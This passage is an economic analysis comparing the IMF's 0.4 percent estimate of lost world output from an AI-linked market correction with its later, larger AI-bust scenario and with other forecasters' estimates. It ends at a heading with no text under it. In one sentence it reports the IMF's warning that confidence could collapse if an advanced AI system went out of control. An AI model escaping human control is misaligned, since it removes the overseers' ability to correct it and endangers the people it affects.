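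Official investors, such as central banks, held $2.35 trillion of US shares in December 2025, according to FRED's *Foreign Portfolio Holdings of U.S. Equity Securities* (2026). That is roughly an eighth of foreign holdings. A central bank has no household spending to cut when its reserves lose value. Private investors hold the rest, and their losses can reach households through savings and pensions.

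The effect on a country's spending depends on the size of its shareholdings relative to its economy and on who bears the loss. Suppose a country's residents own US shares worth half its GDP. A 10 percent fall costs them 5 percent of GDP, and at 3 cents per dollar lost, they reduce their spending by 0.15 percent of GDP. The cut would be smaller if the shares belonged to a pension scheme that promises fixed benefits, since its members would get the same pensions as before.

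European investors are especially exposed, according to Gita Gopinath, a former senior IMF official, in an Economist article reprinted by Ara (2025). Gopinath calculated that a crash on the scale of the dot-com bust could cost foreigners more than $15 trillion, or about 20 percent of output outside the United States. This figure seems too high for losses on US shares alone, because foreigners owned only about $18 trillion of them. Gopinath may have included other assets, such as foreign companies' stakes in their US subsidiaries.

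European households may cut spending less than American ones if technology shares fall. Bigot and Espic report that shares made up 15 percent of household wealth in France in 2025, compared with nearly 40 percent in the United States by their measure. Most of the French holdings are in unlisted firms, often the owner's own business. A fall in the US market would also affect France partly through exports, because American shareholders would buy fewer foreign goods.

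Exchange rates can reduce or increase foreign investors' losses. If US shares fall by 10 percent while the dollar rises by 5 percent against the euro, a European investor loses 5.5 percent in euros. If the dollar falls by 5 percent instead, the loss is 14.5 percent. The dollar has usually risen in past crises, even those that began in the United States. Gopinath doubts that it would do so again, because it fell in 2025 when many economists expected tariffs to push it up. More foreign investors have also started to hedge against changes in the dollar, and those who hedge fully get no benefit if it rises.

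Poorer countries generally own few US shares, but Adrian and Gourinchas warn that many low-income and heavily indebted countries would still sell less abroad and pay more to borrow.

### Why might households cut back less?

Many households have not yet spent their latest gains from shares. The value of their shares rose by $10.7 trillion between March and June 2026, so a 10 percent fall from the June level, a loss of $7.4 trillion, would still leave them richer than in March. A household that had not yet adjusted to the extra wealth could cancel plans for a new kitchen without cutting back on anything it was already buying. But if the baseline forecast had included that planned spending, actual spending would still fall below it.

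The concentration of shares among the rich also limits the effect. Suppose the richest tenth of households, with 87 percent of the shares, cut their spending by 0.8 cents for each dollar lost, and everyone else by 7.5 cents. The average would be about 1.7 cents, roughly half the county estimate. More than half of the cut would come from people who own only 13 percent of the shares. (The groups do not match exactly, because Beach and colleagues sorted households by income rather than wealth.)

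However, the wealthiest households have consistently accounted for about 40 percent of all spending over 25 years, according to Pantheon estimates reported by Axios, so even a small change in their spending matters to shops.

The effect on spending may also depend on dividends. Di Maggio and colleagues found that Swedish shareholders adjust their spending more in response to dividends than to changes in share prices. If companies kept paying their usual dividends, shareholders would have the same dividend income to spend, even though their shares were worth less.

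### Why might they cut back more?

People close to retirement have little time to recover from a loss. A 60-year-old with $400,000 of shares in a retirement account would lose $40,000 if prices fell 10 percent. Replacing that within five years would mean saving an extra $8,000 a year, or 20 cents for every dollar lost. A 35-year-old with the same loss can wait for prices to recover and buy new shares more cheaply in the meantime. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues estimate that about a third of household share wealth is in retirement accounts.

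Some economists think that the growing number of retirees has pushed the average marginal propensity to consume (MPC) above 30 cents on the dollar, according to Marketplace (2024). This is hard to believe, because a 10 percent fall in shares would then reduce American spending by about 5 percent of GDP, more than the whole economy shrank in the recession of 2008–09.

Fear of losing a job can make people save more whether or not they own shares. Bigot and Espic warn that a sharp market fall could damage household confidence and make loans harder to get, which would reduce spending further. Rising share prices had allowed households to borrow more easily and set aside less money for emergencies. The Economist noted that Americans were saving less than before the pandemic, so they would have to increase their saving by more if their shares stopped adding to their wealth.

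## How severe is the assumed shock?

The shock behind the 0.4 percent loss is mild compared with the dot-com bust of 2000–02. In advanced economies, corporate spreads rise by less than a third as much as US spreads did then. US shares fall only modestly, and the scenario assumes that no company cancels a data centre because AI has disappointed. It looks more like 2022, when US shares fell by a quarter and the economy kept growing. Forecasters who modelled a harsher AI slump got losses roughly two to three times as large, and their harsher assumptions can explain most of the difference.

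### The dot-com bust as a yardstick

In the late 1990s investors paid very high prices for shares in internet and telecoms companies, many of which had no profits. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell 49 percent between March 2000 and October 2002. The Nasdaq index, which contains more technology firms, fell 78 percent.

Lenders became more cautious too. In March 2000, US companies with a Baa credit rating, the lowest tier of investment grade, paid about 2.1 percentage points more than the government to borrow. By October 2002 they paid about 3.8 points more. Their borrowing rate still fell, from about 8.4 to 7.7 percent, because government bond yields fell further as the Federal Reserve cut interest rates.

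| | Dot-com bust, 2000–02 | IMF's financial layer |
|---|---|---|
| US shares | S&P 500 down 49 percent, Nasdaq down 78 percent | "Modest decline", no percentage given |
| Corporate spreads | Up about 170 basis points (US, Baa) | Up 50 basis points in advanced economies and China, 100 in other emerging markets |
| US technology investment | Down by somewhat less than 1 percent of GDP | No separate cut |
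| World growth | From about 4.8 percent in 2000 to 2.5 percent in 2001 | 0.4 points below baseline in 2026 |

The drop in world growth from 2000 to 2001 exaggerates the damage because 2000 was an unusually good year. Growth averaged 3.7 percent from 2000 to 2019, according to the IMF, so 2001 was about 1.2 points below that average. That shortfall is three times the 0.4 percent loss in the AI downside scenario and equals the loss from all five layers of Scenario A. Factors other than technology also contributed. The Federal Reserve had raised its interest rate to 6.5 percent by May 2000, Japan was in recession, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 hurt travel and confidence.

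The missing cut in technology investment is the most important difference. By the calculation used above for cancelled orders, a cut worth 0.9 percent of US GDP would lower world output by about 0.2 percent today, not counting any effect on share prices or credit.

### A severe warning and a mild simulation

The October 2025 WEO contains both the severe case and the mild one. In its list of risks, the IMF said an AI bust could rival the dot-com crash because a few technology firms dominate the share indices and loosely regulated private lenders have paid for much of the industry's expansion. It also expected a slow recovery, since too much capital would have gone to too few firms and governments would have little money for a rescue.

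IMF officials described the risk in similar terms that week. Gourinchas said the surge in technology investment had "echoes" of the dot-com boom, and Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, warned that market sentiment "can turn on a dime", according to GlobalMarkets' *US and world economy at risk from AI bust* (2025). Marieke Blom, chief economist at the bank ING, told the same publication that AI spending accounted for about a third of US growth, and doubted that technology could remain the only growing part of US investment for more than another year.

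In the box, Bebee, Muir and Portillo simulated something much smaller, which was reasonable for a layer meant to amplify other shocks.

### How overvalued were US shares?

The IMF had grounds for expecting something milder than 2000–02 because earnings were strong and Adrian and Gourinchas, in their January blog post, put overvaluation at about half the dot-com level. In Brussels, Gourinchas called the overvaluation "modest so far" by comparison, according to the IMF transcript.

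Half the overvaluation could still mean a large fall. If a share trades at a fraction *v* above what it is worth, returning to its proper value takes off

*v* / (1 + *v*)

If the whole 49 percent fall in the S&P 500 corrected overvaluation, a share worth $100 had been trading at about $196. With half the overvaluation it would trade at $148, and would have to fall 32 percent to return to $100. But profits also fell in 2001, which justified part of the drop in prices. If overvaluation explains a fall of only 33 percent, the equivalent today is 20 percent. The IMF has not published a forecast of this kind, and prices can overshoot in both directions, but a fall of either 20 or 32 percent seems too large to call a "modest decline".

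Strong earnings are also less reassuring than they seem, because some of the profits come from the investment boom itself. Suppose a chip maker spends $1 million making a server rack and sells it to a cloud company for $3 million. The chip maker books a $2 million profit at once. The cloud company spreads its $3 million cost over six years, so it records only a $0.5 million expense in the first year. Together, the two companies report $1.5 million of extra profit before anyone has paid to use the rack. If orders then stop, the chip maker's profit disappears, while the cloud company keeps recording the $0.5 million expense for five more years.

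The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, found that heavy investment and rising prices for data-centre components had increased the profits and market values of a small number of producers, according to the Chinese news report *全球经济面临哪些AI风险？* (Yicai, 2026). A price-to-earnings ratio looks moderate when earnings are temporarily high, so it can understate how far prices might fall.

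### Three reasons why losses could spread

After presenting the 0.4 percent estimate, Gourinchas gave three reasons why even a moderate correction could have broad effects. Many important AI firms were not listed on a stock exchange, and their debts could be large. The US stock market had grown much larger relative to the economy. Foreigners also owned far more US shares than in the past.

Unlisted firms worry economists because outsiders learn about their problems late. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, had no daily share price in January 2026 and did not have to publish quarterly accounts. A lender to such a firm may have no warning until the firm asks for easier terms.

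Lower overvaluation is much less reassuring because the market is now larger relative to US output than it was in 2001. Based on the blog post's ratios of market value to output, a fall of about 29 percent would now destroy as much wealth relative to output as a 49 percent fall from the 2001 level.

Foreign owners spread the losses abroad, and they may also sell. According to GlobalMarkets, Brad Setser of the Council on Foreign Relations has shown that foreign investors pulled money out of the United States in the 2008–09 crisis. The dollar rose anyway, because traders who had borrowed dollars to invest elsewhere had to buy them back. Setser also found that most of the recent inflows came from investors seeking high returns rather than from central banks seeking safety. Such investors have less reason than central banks to stay when returns are poor.

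GIMF models an average borrower and limited financial links between countries, so it can capture little of this. Unless the IMF's economists added these effects by hand, the 0.4 percent leaves most of them out. Gourinchas seems to have meant them as reasons the true loss could be larger.

### Debt, circular deals and ageing chips

Debt makes a fall in the value of AI equipment more dangerous. If a company owns $10 billion of data centres and has no debt, a 30 percent fall in their value costs its shareholders 30 percent of their stake. If it has borrowed $6 billion, the same fall cuts the shareholders' stake from $4 billion to $1 billion, a loss of 75 percent. A fall of more than 40 percent would leave lenders with losses too.

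The big cloud providers entered the boom with plenty of cash, according to Atsi Sheth, chief credit officer at the rating agency Moody's, cited by ifeng. Smaller firms and borrowing that is hard to see pose a greater risk. The OECD (2025) examined 91 listed AI technology firms in 13 economies and found that they had accumulated substantial debt, even though they were relying more on share capital. This debt included private debt and bonds backed by mortgages on commercial property such as data centres.

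An investor may therefore be exposed to the same risk through several investments. A pension fund could hold an AI company's bonds, a share of the mortgage on its data centre, and a stake in a private fund that lent it money. All three lose value if the company fails. The OECD warned that defaults could be highly correlated across such products.

Banks are also exposed, because they lend to private credit funds and promise them more cash in an emergency. The OECD cited the September 2025 bankruptcy of First Brands, a US maker of car parts, as an example of how trouble in private debt markets can threaten banks. It also found that companies as a whole were in decent shape, with debt and debt payments close to their ten-year averages relative to the economy. That supports the IMF's assumption of a modest rise in spreads for ordinary borrowers, but it is weak evidence about AI firms.

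Circular deals link AI companies' fortunes. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends the money on the chip maker's processors. The chip maker reports $10 billion of sales and owns a $10 billion stake. If the developer fails, the chip maker loses the stake and a major customer at the same time. The telecoms equipment makers Lucent and Nortel had this problem in the dot-com bust, after lending customers money to buy their products.

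Such deals can be sound. If the developer earns enough from paying customers, the chip maker gets its money back and more. But while the chip maker's own money is funding the developer's purchases, sales figures are poor evidence of how much customers want AI.

Chips also make weak collateral, because new ones improve so quickly. According to Yicai's report on the OECD, computing performance per dollar improves 49 percent a year for the most advanced AI chips. At that rate, a dollar buys about 3.3 times as much computing after three years (1.49³), so new equipment can do the work of a chip that cost $100 for about $30.

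Company accounts may show a much higher value. If the owner spreads the $100 cost evenly over six years, the accounts still value the chip at $50 after three. A lender who advanced $60, to be repaid in equal yearly amounts over five years, is then owed $24, which the chip just covers. If the borrower pays only interest and owes the whole $60 at the end, the lender is $30 short. Resale prices may hold up better while chips are scarce, but a slump would end that scarcity.

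GIMF's financial accelerator captures a simple version of this process, but for an average company whose machines wear out at an ordinary pace.

### How likely did the IMF think it was?

The IMF gave no probability for the AI correction, the financial layer or Scenario A as a whole. In January it said that the risks to its forecast were "tilted to the downside", meaning that growth was more likely to fall below the forecast than to exceed it, and it cited AI as one of the reasons.

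The probabilities in the October box come from a separate model of the Group of Twenty (G20) large economies. The economists estimated past shocks from historical data, drew from them repeatedly to simulate many possible futures, and adjusted the results to match the IMF's assessment of financial risks. They put the chance of world growth below 2 percent in 2026 at about 25 percent, and the chance of a US recession, defined as growth below 0.8 percent for the year, at about 30 percent.

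These figures cover every possible cause, from wars to pandemics, so they don't give the probability of an AI bust. They also refer to world growth below 2 percent, a much worse outcome than the scenario's. Growth has fallen that low only about five times since 1970, and 2001 was not one of them. To reach 2 percent, growth would have to fall 1.1 points short of October's 3.1 percent baseline, nearly three times the scenario's 0.4.

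The same figures do show how ordinary a 0.4 point shortfall is. If possible growth rates follow a bell curve centred on 3.1 percent, a 25 percent chance of falling below 2 percent implies a standard deviation of

1.1 / 0.674 ≈ 1.6 points

On that curve, the chance of growth below 2.7 percent is about 40 percent. The IMF's distribution is skewed towards bad outcomes, so the true figure may differ somewhat. World growth often misses forecasts by 0.4 points for many different reasons, so the effect of an AI correction would be hard to identify in the 2026 growth figure.

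Economists writing on the European Central Bank's blog in August 2026 concluded from research on past technological revolutions that a correction was likely, according to Reuters' *AI market correction is coming, ECB blog predicts* (2026). This does not contradict the IMF's more cautious view, because a correction can be likely at some point without being likely in a particular year.

### What did other forecasters find?

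Bloomberg's economists modelled a much harsher slump in late 2026. US shares fall by 20 percent, uncertainty jumps, credit spreads widen and companies temporarily stop investing in data centres. World output is 1.3 percent lower in the first year, a loss of about $1.6 trillion, and US growth nearly stops, the Bloomberg analyst Ana Galvao told Yicai. Galvao added that the loss could be larger if the slump disrupted banks.

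The OECD published its own downside scenario on 4 December 2026. The News International's *OECD flags two major threats to the world’s economy* (2026) describes the shock as an AI-driven stock market crash combined with persistently high energy prices, reducing world growth by 0.7 percentage points in 2027 and 0.6 points in 2028. Yicai describes the financial part as a further correction in world share prices with higher risk premiums, which sounds less dramatic than a crash. The OECD's chief economist, Stefano Scarpetta, nonetheless called it a "pretty doom and gloom scenario" (Common Dreams, *‘A Pretty Doom and Gloom Scenario’*, 2026).

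In the Economist article on a dot-com-sized crash, Gopinath gives an estimate for the United States only. She estimates that American households would lose about $20 trillion and that lower consumption would reduce US growth by about 2 percentage points, not counting any fall in investment. At 3.2 cents of spending per dollar lost, a $20 trillion loss would cut spending by $640 billion, which is also 2 percent of US GDP.

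| Estimate | Shock | Model | Horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMF, October 2025 | Spreads up 50–100 basis points, modest fall in US shares | GIMF | 2026 | World output down 0.4 percent |
| Goldman Sachs | Lasting 10 percent fall in share prices | Not stated | Not stated | US growth down 0.5 points |
| Gopinath | Crash on the scale of the dot-com bust | Wealth effect on consumption | Not stated | US growth down about 2 points |
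| Bloomberg, in Yicai | US shares down 20 percent, wider spreads, pause in data-centre investment | Not stated | First year | World output down 1.3 percent |
| OECD, in The News International | Fall in share prices and high energy prices | Probably NiGEM | 2027 and 2028 | World growth down 0.7 and 0.6 points |

The IMF's October 2026 scenario for an AI bust, in its *World Economic Outlook* (2026), also produced a far larger loss than 0.4 percent.

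These results differ partly because they use different units. Gopinath's 2 points of US growth equal 0.5 percent of world output at market exchange rates and 0.3 percent at PPP, counting only the United States. Bloomberg's $1.6 trillion is 1.3 percent of about $123 trillion, which is roughly world output at market exchange rates, so its estimate gives US losses more weight than the IMF's usual method does. The OECD's figures are reductions in growth over two years. Its baseline has the world growing by 3.3 percent in both years, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026), so growth would fall to 2.6 and then 2.7 percent, and output would end 2028 about 1.3 percent below baseline.

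Most of the gap between the IMF's and Bloomberg's estimates could come from the shocks they assume. If Bloomberg's fall in shares and rise in spreads are twice the IMF's, and GIMF's results double with them, the loss is 0.8 percent. The four largest cloud companies plan to spend about 2.3 percent of US GDP in 2026, and Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate for all US data-centre spending averages 3.6 percent a year. A six-month halt in this spending would therefore reduce world output by another 0.3 to 0.5 percent, bringing the total to 1.1 to 1.3 percent, close to Bloomberg's figure. The doubling and the six months are guesses, so this calculation shows only that the two models could give similar results for the same shock.

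The OECD's result is harder to compare because it includes high energy prices. Expensive oil lowers growth directly and keeps inflation high, which makes central banks slower to cut interest rates when shares fall. The AI part of the 0.7 points must therefore be smaller than the total.

Differences between models probably matter more for the timing and spread of losses. The OECD usually runs such scenarios on NiGEM, a global model from the National Institute of Economic and Social Research in London. NiGEM includes share prices, which affect household wealth and spending, whereas GIMF's users have to improvise a stock market. A model without GIMF's perfect foresight could also produce a slower and longer slump.

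### Is 0.4 percent too low?

The 0.4 percent estimate may be too low because the scenario leaves out a cut in AI investment, the debts of AI firms and a fall in shares anywhere near as large as those in past technology busts. Governments and central banks also have less room to help than they did in 2001. That year the Federal Reserve cut its interest rate by 4.75 percentage points, and the US government had begun the downturn with a budget surplus. At the start of 2026 the Federal Reserve's rate was only 3.5 to 3.75 percent, and the government was running a large deficit. This limited room to help is also why the economists on the ECB blog were most worried about a correction that coincides with wider market instability.

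The lack of room to cut interest rates hardly matters in a moderate correction, though. Offsetting a 50-basis-point rise in spreads takes rate cuts of about the same size, rather than cuts of nearly 5 percentage points. The 0.4 percent figure is far too low for a bust, but the IMF did not present it as an estimate of one.

Experience in 2022 suggests that a 0.4 percent loss in world output is a reasonable estimate for the shock the IMF described. The S&P 500 fell by 25 percent between January and October, and the spread on Baa bonds widened by about half a percentage point, almost exactly the IMF's assumption for advanced economies. The United States avoided a recession, even though the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates quickly.

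The economy had two advantages in 2022 that it might lack in an AI correction. American households still had savings from the pandemic, whereas the OECD, according to Xinhua, warned in December 2026 that many households had been drawing on their savings to keep spending. Investors in 2022 were also reacting mainly to inflation and higher interest rates, so technology companies had little reason to doubt that their equipment would be useful, and their investment kept growing. If AI shares fell by a quarter because customers were not paying enough for AI, cloud companies would have a much stronger reason to stop building.

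## Why did the IMF's October 2026 scenario show a larger loss?

In October 2026 the IMF modelled what would happen if AI itself disappointed investors. By 2028, world output was about 1.1 percent below baseline, nearly three times January's 0.4 percent. The new scenario includes a drop in AI investment, which January's lacked, a much deeper fall in share prices, and more time for the damage to build up. A rough calculation suggests that these differences explain about half of the additional loss. Most of the unexplained loss is outside the United States.

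### Three futures for AI

Kurtenbach reported that the baseline forecast in the IMF's October 2026 World Economic Outlook assumes the boom in AI demand will moderate. The scenarios therefore start from a forecast that already includes some cooling. ifeng describes three of them.

In the most optimistic scenario, companies build more data centres than in the baseline, and the productivity gains are larger and come sooner. Growth is strong, and inflation stays under control because supply grows along with demand. World output is 0.6 percent above baseline by 2029, according to China Securities Journal's *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期* (2026). The United States and Asia gain most. China's output is 0.7 percent higher because of domestic investment and its central place in Asian supply chains.

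In the second scenario, AI works as promised, but chip makers and other suppliers cannot keep up with demand. Cloud companies bid against each other for chips, and against other buyers for electricity, land and electricians. Inflation and interest rates rise and growth slows for a while, though the productivity gains still arrive eventually. The IMF already saw some of this happening. Spending on chips, data centres, power plants and cooling had raised demand for skilled workers and energy before AI had made the wider economy much more productive.

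Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh sounded less worried. He expected some short-term problems but called AI a positive supply shock, which can increase what the economy is able to produce without necessarily raising inflation. The disagreement is largely about timing. Georgieva (2026), in *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong*, describes AI as raising demand now and supply later, with the supply boost perhaps adding half a percentage point to annual growth over the next decade. Central banks have to deal with the extra demand until the extra supply arrives.

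In the third scenario, the bust, investors lose confidence because AI falls short of expectations or AI companies earn far less than investors had hoped. US investment falls, Asian exporters lose orders, share prices plunge and the dollar weakens. The IMF also warned that confidence could collapse if an advanced AI system went out of control or someone used one in a devastating cyberattack, so a bust could begin while AI companies' sales were still growing.

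The IMF stressed that the bust was not a forecast, and did not say which scenario was most likely. One scenario could also follow another. Georgieva said in Bangkok that people tend to expect too much of a new technology in the short run and too little in the long run. If people give up on AI because it does not raise productivity immediately, the bust could come first and the gains years later.

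The IMF's January estimates of a gain and a loss came from unrelated scenarios, one about AI and the other mostly about credit. The October estimates are easier to compare because both concern AI, although the gain is for 2029 and the loss is for 2028.

### What do the reported losses measure?

News reports gave very different figures for the bust. CFi's *IMF预警AI泡沫破裂风险* (2026), from a Chinese financial news site, has the most straightforward ones.

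| Report | Figures for the bust | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| CFi | World GDP 1.1 percent lower and US output 1.8 percent lower by 2028 | Level of output relative to baseline |
| ifeng, relaying the Wall Street Journal | Up to 1.3 points off world growth in 2028 | Unclear, perhaps also a level |
| Yicai | World GDP, investment and consumption down by up to 0.4, 1.3 and 0.6 points by 2028 | Perhaps only part of the scenario |

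The IMF's chart of the results is titled "Impact of Scenarios on the Level of GDP", which matches CFi's wording. So 1.1 and 1.8 percent are the safest figures to compare with January's 0.4 percent, which is also a loss in the level of output.

If the 1.3-point figure refers to lower growth in 2028, output in 2027 would have to be about 0.2 percent above baseline for output in 2028 to be only 1.1 percent below it. That could happen if the boom first ran ahead of the IMF's forecast and then collapsed, but it seems more likely that somebody mislabelled the number.

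Different country weights could explain it. At PPP, the United States produces about 15 percent of world output. If the US loses 1.8 percent and the world 1.1 percent, the rest of the world must lose

(1.1 − 0.15 × 1.8) / 0.85 ≈ 1.0 percent

At market exchange rates, the US accounts for about 26 percent of world output, and the same losses add up to a world total of 1.2 percent. Rich Asian technology exporters also have a larger share at market rates, so the total could reach 1.3 percent if they lose more than average. The 1.3 figure may instead come from a mix-up with the fall in investment, which is also 1.3 in Yicai's *IMF答一财* (2026).

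Yicai's own figures, 1.3 for investment and 0.6 for consumption, are the hardest to interpret. They make more sense as percentage falls in each kind of spending than as contributions to the loss of GDP. Contributions of that size would add up to 1.9 points, and the world as a whole has no foreign trade to bring that down to 0.4. Investment is about a quarter of world output and household consumption a little over half, so the percentage falls would together lower output by nearly 0.7 percent. That is still more than 0.4, but the largest falls may come in different years.

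Yicai attributes these losses to an unwinding of AI investment, which sounds narrower than the full bust, so they may come from one layer, as the 0.4 percent did in October 2025. Alternatively, Yicai's 0.4 percent may be the loss of growth in a single year, and three such years would add up to roughly the 1.1 percent that CFi reported. Either way, the match with January's 0.4 percent, which was a figure for 2026, is a coincidence.

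### How the two designs differ

In the October 2025 layer, AI was only one reason for a fall in share prices. In the October 2026 scenario, disappointment with AI starts the whole chain of events. The IMF covered commodity and bond markets in a separate scenario, so readers no longer have to distinguish the effects of AI from those of everything else.

| | Financial layer, October 2025 | AI bust, October 2026 |
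|---|---|---|
| What starts it | Other shocks in the scenario | AI or its profits disappoint investors |
| AI investment | No separate cut | Falls |
| Productivity | No change linked to AI | May fall short of expectations |
| Share prices | Modest fall in the US | Plunge |
| Credit | Corporate spreads up 50–100 basis points | Tighter, by an unreported amount |
| Dollar | No separate shock | Weakens |
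| Year of the quoted loss | 2026, the first year | 2028 |
| World output | −0.4 percent | −1.1 percent |
| US output | Probably close to the world average | −1.8 percent |

The way the losses are split between countries is strong evidence that the IMF was modelling a different kind of event. When credit tightens everywhere, the United States loses about as much as other countries. In the AI bust, it loses nearly twice as much as the rest of the world, as one would expect when American companies cancel the projects and American households own most of the shares.

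A weaker dollar helps US exporters, so without it the US loss would probably be larger than 1.8 percent. It adds to the losses of foreign shareholders who have not hedged against it, but it helps emerging-market companies that owe dollars, because their debt shrinks in local currency.

The baseline explains little of the difference between the two losses. Xinhua's *IMF, World Bank warn of mounting debt, divergent AI boom* (2026) quotes Georgieva as saying that the forecast for 2026 growth was 3.1 percent in both October 2025 and October 2026. The world economy was more exposed to AI by the second date, as the four largest cloud companies had raised their 2026 spending plans by about $90 billion since January. A 30 percent cut would therefore be $27 billion larger, but that would lower world output by only about 0.02 percent more.

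### How much does each difference explain?

The estimates from earlier sections can be added up to see whether they come anywhere near the IMF's result. Suppose that a bust starts in 2027 and combines three things:

- Credit tightens as much as in the October 2025 layer, which assumed a fall in US shares of, say, 10 percent.
- AI investment falls by 1 percent of US GDP, or about $320 billion.
- US shares fall by 20 percent instead of 10 and stay down, so by 2028 households have had nearly two years to adjust.

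Only the first of these has settings from the IMF. The other two are guesses at what the IMF might mean by a bust.

| Source of the loss | US output, percent | World output at PPP, percent |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 financial layer | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Cut in AI investment | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Deeper fall in shares, with more time to take effect | 0.91 | 0.13 |
| Total | 1.71 | 0.77 |
| IMF's AI bust | 1.8 | 1.1 |

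On these assumptions, the cut in AI investment explains about a third of the 0.7-point gap between the IMF's two world estimates, and the deeper and longer fall in share prices explains about a fifth. Nearly half of the gap remains unexplained. The close match for the United States suggests that the assumed shocks are about the right size, though other combinations of shocks would also produce that match.

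A steeper fall in share prices does not close the gap in the estimate of the world loss. If US shares fall by 30 percent and the investment cut is half as large, the US loss rises to about 2 percent, which is more than the IMF's figure, but the world loss is still only about 0.7 percent. Whatever explains the remaining gap must therefore reduce output mostly outside the United States.

Lost orders for equipment are too small to explain the loss outside the United States. A cut worth 1 percent of US GDP would lower output in the rest of the world by about 0.2 percent, but the IMF's figures imply a loss of about 1 percent. If every dollar of income lost by suppliers led to another 50 cents of lost spending, the total would still be only about 0.3 percent.

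Share prices outside the United States probably matter more. A stock market's beta to AI shares is how far it tends to move when those shares move by 1 percent. A market with a beta of 1.2 tends to fall by 24 percent when AI shares fall by 20 percent. The IMF found that Asia's advanced stock markets have high betas to AI shares, according to Yicai, while the euro area, the UK and most emerging markets have low ones. Investors in low-beta countries could still lose money, because they greatly increased their holdings of big American AI companies between 2022 and 2026. The calculation above leaves out both the falls in stock markets outside the United States and foreign investors' losses on American shares.

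The IMF may have assumed a larger rise in credit spreads than in October 2025, especially for emerging markets, which could explain the rest of the difference. Each additional 50 basis points would lower output by nearly as much as the credit layer of the October 2025 scenario did.

The IMF's own figures lead to a similar estimate. In its October 2025 upside scenario, the benefits of AI added 0.3 percent to world output in the first year. Treating that gain as a loss and adding it to the credit shock gives a loss of 0.7 percent, which again leaves about 0.4 percent to explain. This is a rough method, because companies can abandon a data centre much faster than they can build one.

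The effect of the longer horizon is difficult to separate from the size of the shock. If the 1.1 percent loss built up evenly over 2027 and 2028, output would be about 0.55 percent below baseline after the first year, not much worse than January's 0.4 percent. But investment usually falls quickly, so more of the loss might come in the first year. If the IMF used GIMF again, it had to add falling share prices and a cut in AI investment, which the published model does not include. How it added them could also easily change the result by one or two tenths of a percentage point.

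### What the IMF said in between

The IMF ranked AI lower among its concerns in April 2026 because of the war in the Middle East, so its worry about AI did not grow steadily during the year. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook, April 2026* (2026) put a longer conflict and worsening geopolitical divisions ahead of "a reassessment of expectations surrounding artificial‑intelligence‑driven productivity".

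In that report's summary, the IMF also allowed that competition could cut AI companies' profits even if the productivity gains arrived. Suppose an AI service costs $10 a month to run and sells for $20. If rivals force the price down to $11, profit falls by 90 percent while customers get the same service for $9 less. AI companies' shares could then collapse without any loss of productivity. The bust in the October scenario could come from this or from AI failing to deliver the productivity gains, but that failure should do more lasting damage to output.

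In its April report on financial stability, the IMF warned that a long war could also slow AI investment significantly, according to The New Arab's *IMF warns Middle East war driving up financial stability risks*. Higher energy prices raise inflation, which makes lenders more cautious and leaves indebted AI companies short of money. In January, the IMF had warned of the reverse, that disappointment with AI could lead to tighter credit.

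By July the IMF described two opposing forces on world growth, a harmful supply shock from the war and a helpful technology shock from AI, the news site Nukta reported. The IMF judged the risks to be more balanced than in April, but they still included a repricing in financial markets.

IMF staff had also been considering AI's effects without running a model. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from a scenario-planning workshop, in which participants work out how they would respond to several possible futures. Such workshops are good for finding risks that a model leaves out, but they do not produce an estimate of lost output to compare with the 0.4 or 1.1 percent. The note gives its writers' views, which are not necessarily the IMF's.

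In October, the IMF had much better evidence on how an AI slump might spread. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) summarises a review of 14 circular deals since 2023. AI companies had received about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt in exchange for promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue. If a third of that revenue never came, the remaining $930 billion or so would be less than the $950 billion they had received, even before running costs. Georgieva said that large cloud companies' share of new investment-grade bonds had risen from less than 1 percent to 10 percent in two years.

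Athanasios Vamvakidis, a deputy director at the IMF, also explained how a fall in AI shares could tighten credit generally, which the IMF had not explained in January. He told Yicai that the fall might at first stay within the technology sector, since not all other shares had risen with AI. But economic growth had come to depend on AI investment and on the wealth that AI shares had created, so other assets would suffer once spending weakened. Investors were also taking a lot of risk, so they might sell quickly and demand much higher interest from ordinary companies.

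### Less room to respond

Vamvakidis and Wu warned that policymakers could do far less than before to cushion the economy after a shock. High debt limits what governments can spend, while inflation makes central banks reluctant to cut interest rates.

Before the Bangkok meetings, Georgieva said that world public debt was close to its highest level since the Second World War and might soon exceed 100 percent of world output. At that level, a rise of one percentage point in interest rates eventually costs governments an extra 1 percent of output a year, as they refinance old debt at the new rate. Governments can still borrow to pay for a rescue, but lenders may charge more just when tax receipts are falling. Georgieva told the meeting that the ability to manoeuvre was "impaired by a heavy load of public debt".

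How central banks respond to the bust depends on what it does to prices. The IMF expected world inflation of 4.7 percent in 2026 and 4.1 percent in 2027. Vamvakidis said that central banks would focus on controlling inflation unless the shock was deflationary, and that markets should not count on policymakers to rescue them.

An AI bust would probably lower inflation in most countries, since companies would stop competing for chips, power and builders, and shareholders would spend less. Central banks could then cut interest rates, as the IMF recommended in January. The Federal Reserve would have a harder choice, because a weaker dollar makes imports more expensive. If oil prices jumped at the same time, the Fed might not cut at all. In the earlier GIMF illustration, the loss from tighter credit roughly doubled when central banks could not respond, so the assumption about interest rates could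 account for a good part of the unexplained loss.

Banks might not be able to help much either. Vamvakidis and Wu report that in the IMF's latest stress test, banks holding 22 percent of global banking assets fell below regulators' capital requirements, up from 18 percent a year earlier. The test was not about AI, but banks short of capital would have to lend less in any severe downturn. Private lending funds have also promised companies cash on demand, and many borrowers could ask for it at once.

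Asia would face the bust with weak public finances and a heavy dependence on AI exports. In its regional report, the IMF told governments there to broaden their sources of growth, according to Dow Jones' *Asia's Uneven Economic Resilience Faces Stress Tests, IMF Says* (2026). Vamvakidis and Wu advised emerging economies to rebuild their reserves while borrowing was still fairly cheap. They also wanted regulators to limit bank lending to AI companies and private credit funds, which would reduce the losses without requiring government spending after a crash.

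## Did events in 2026 bear out the warning?

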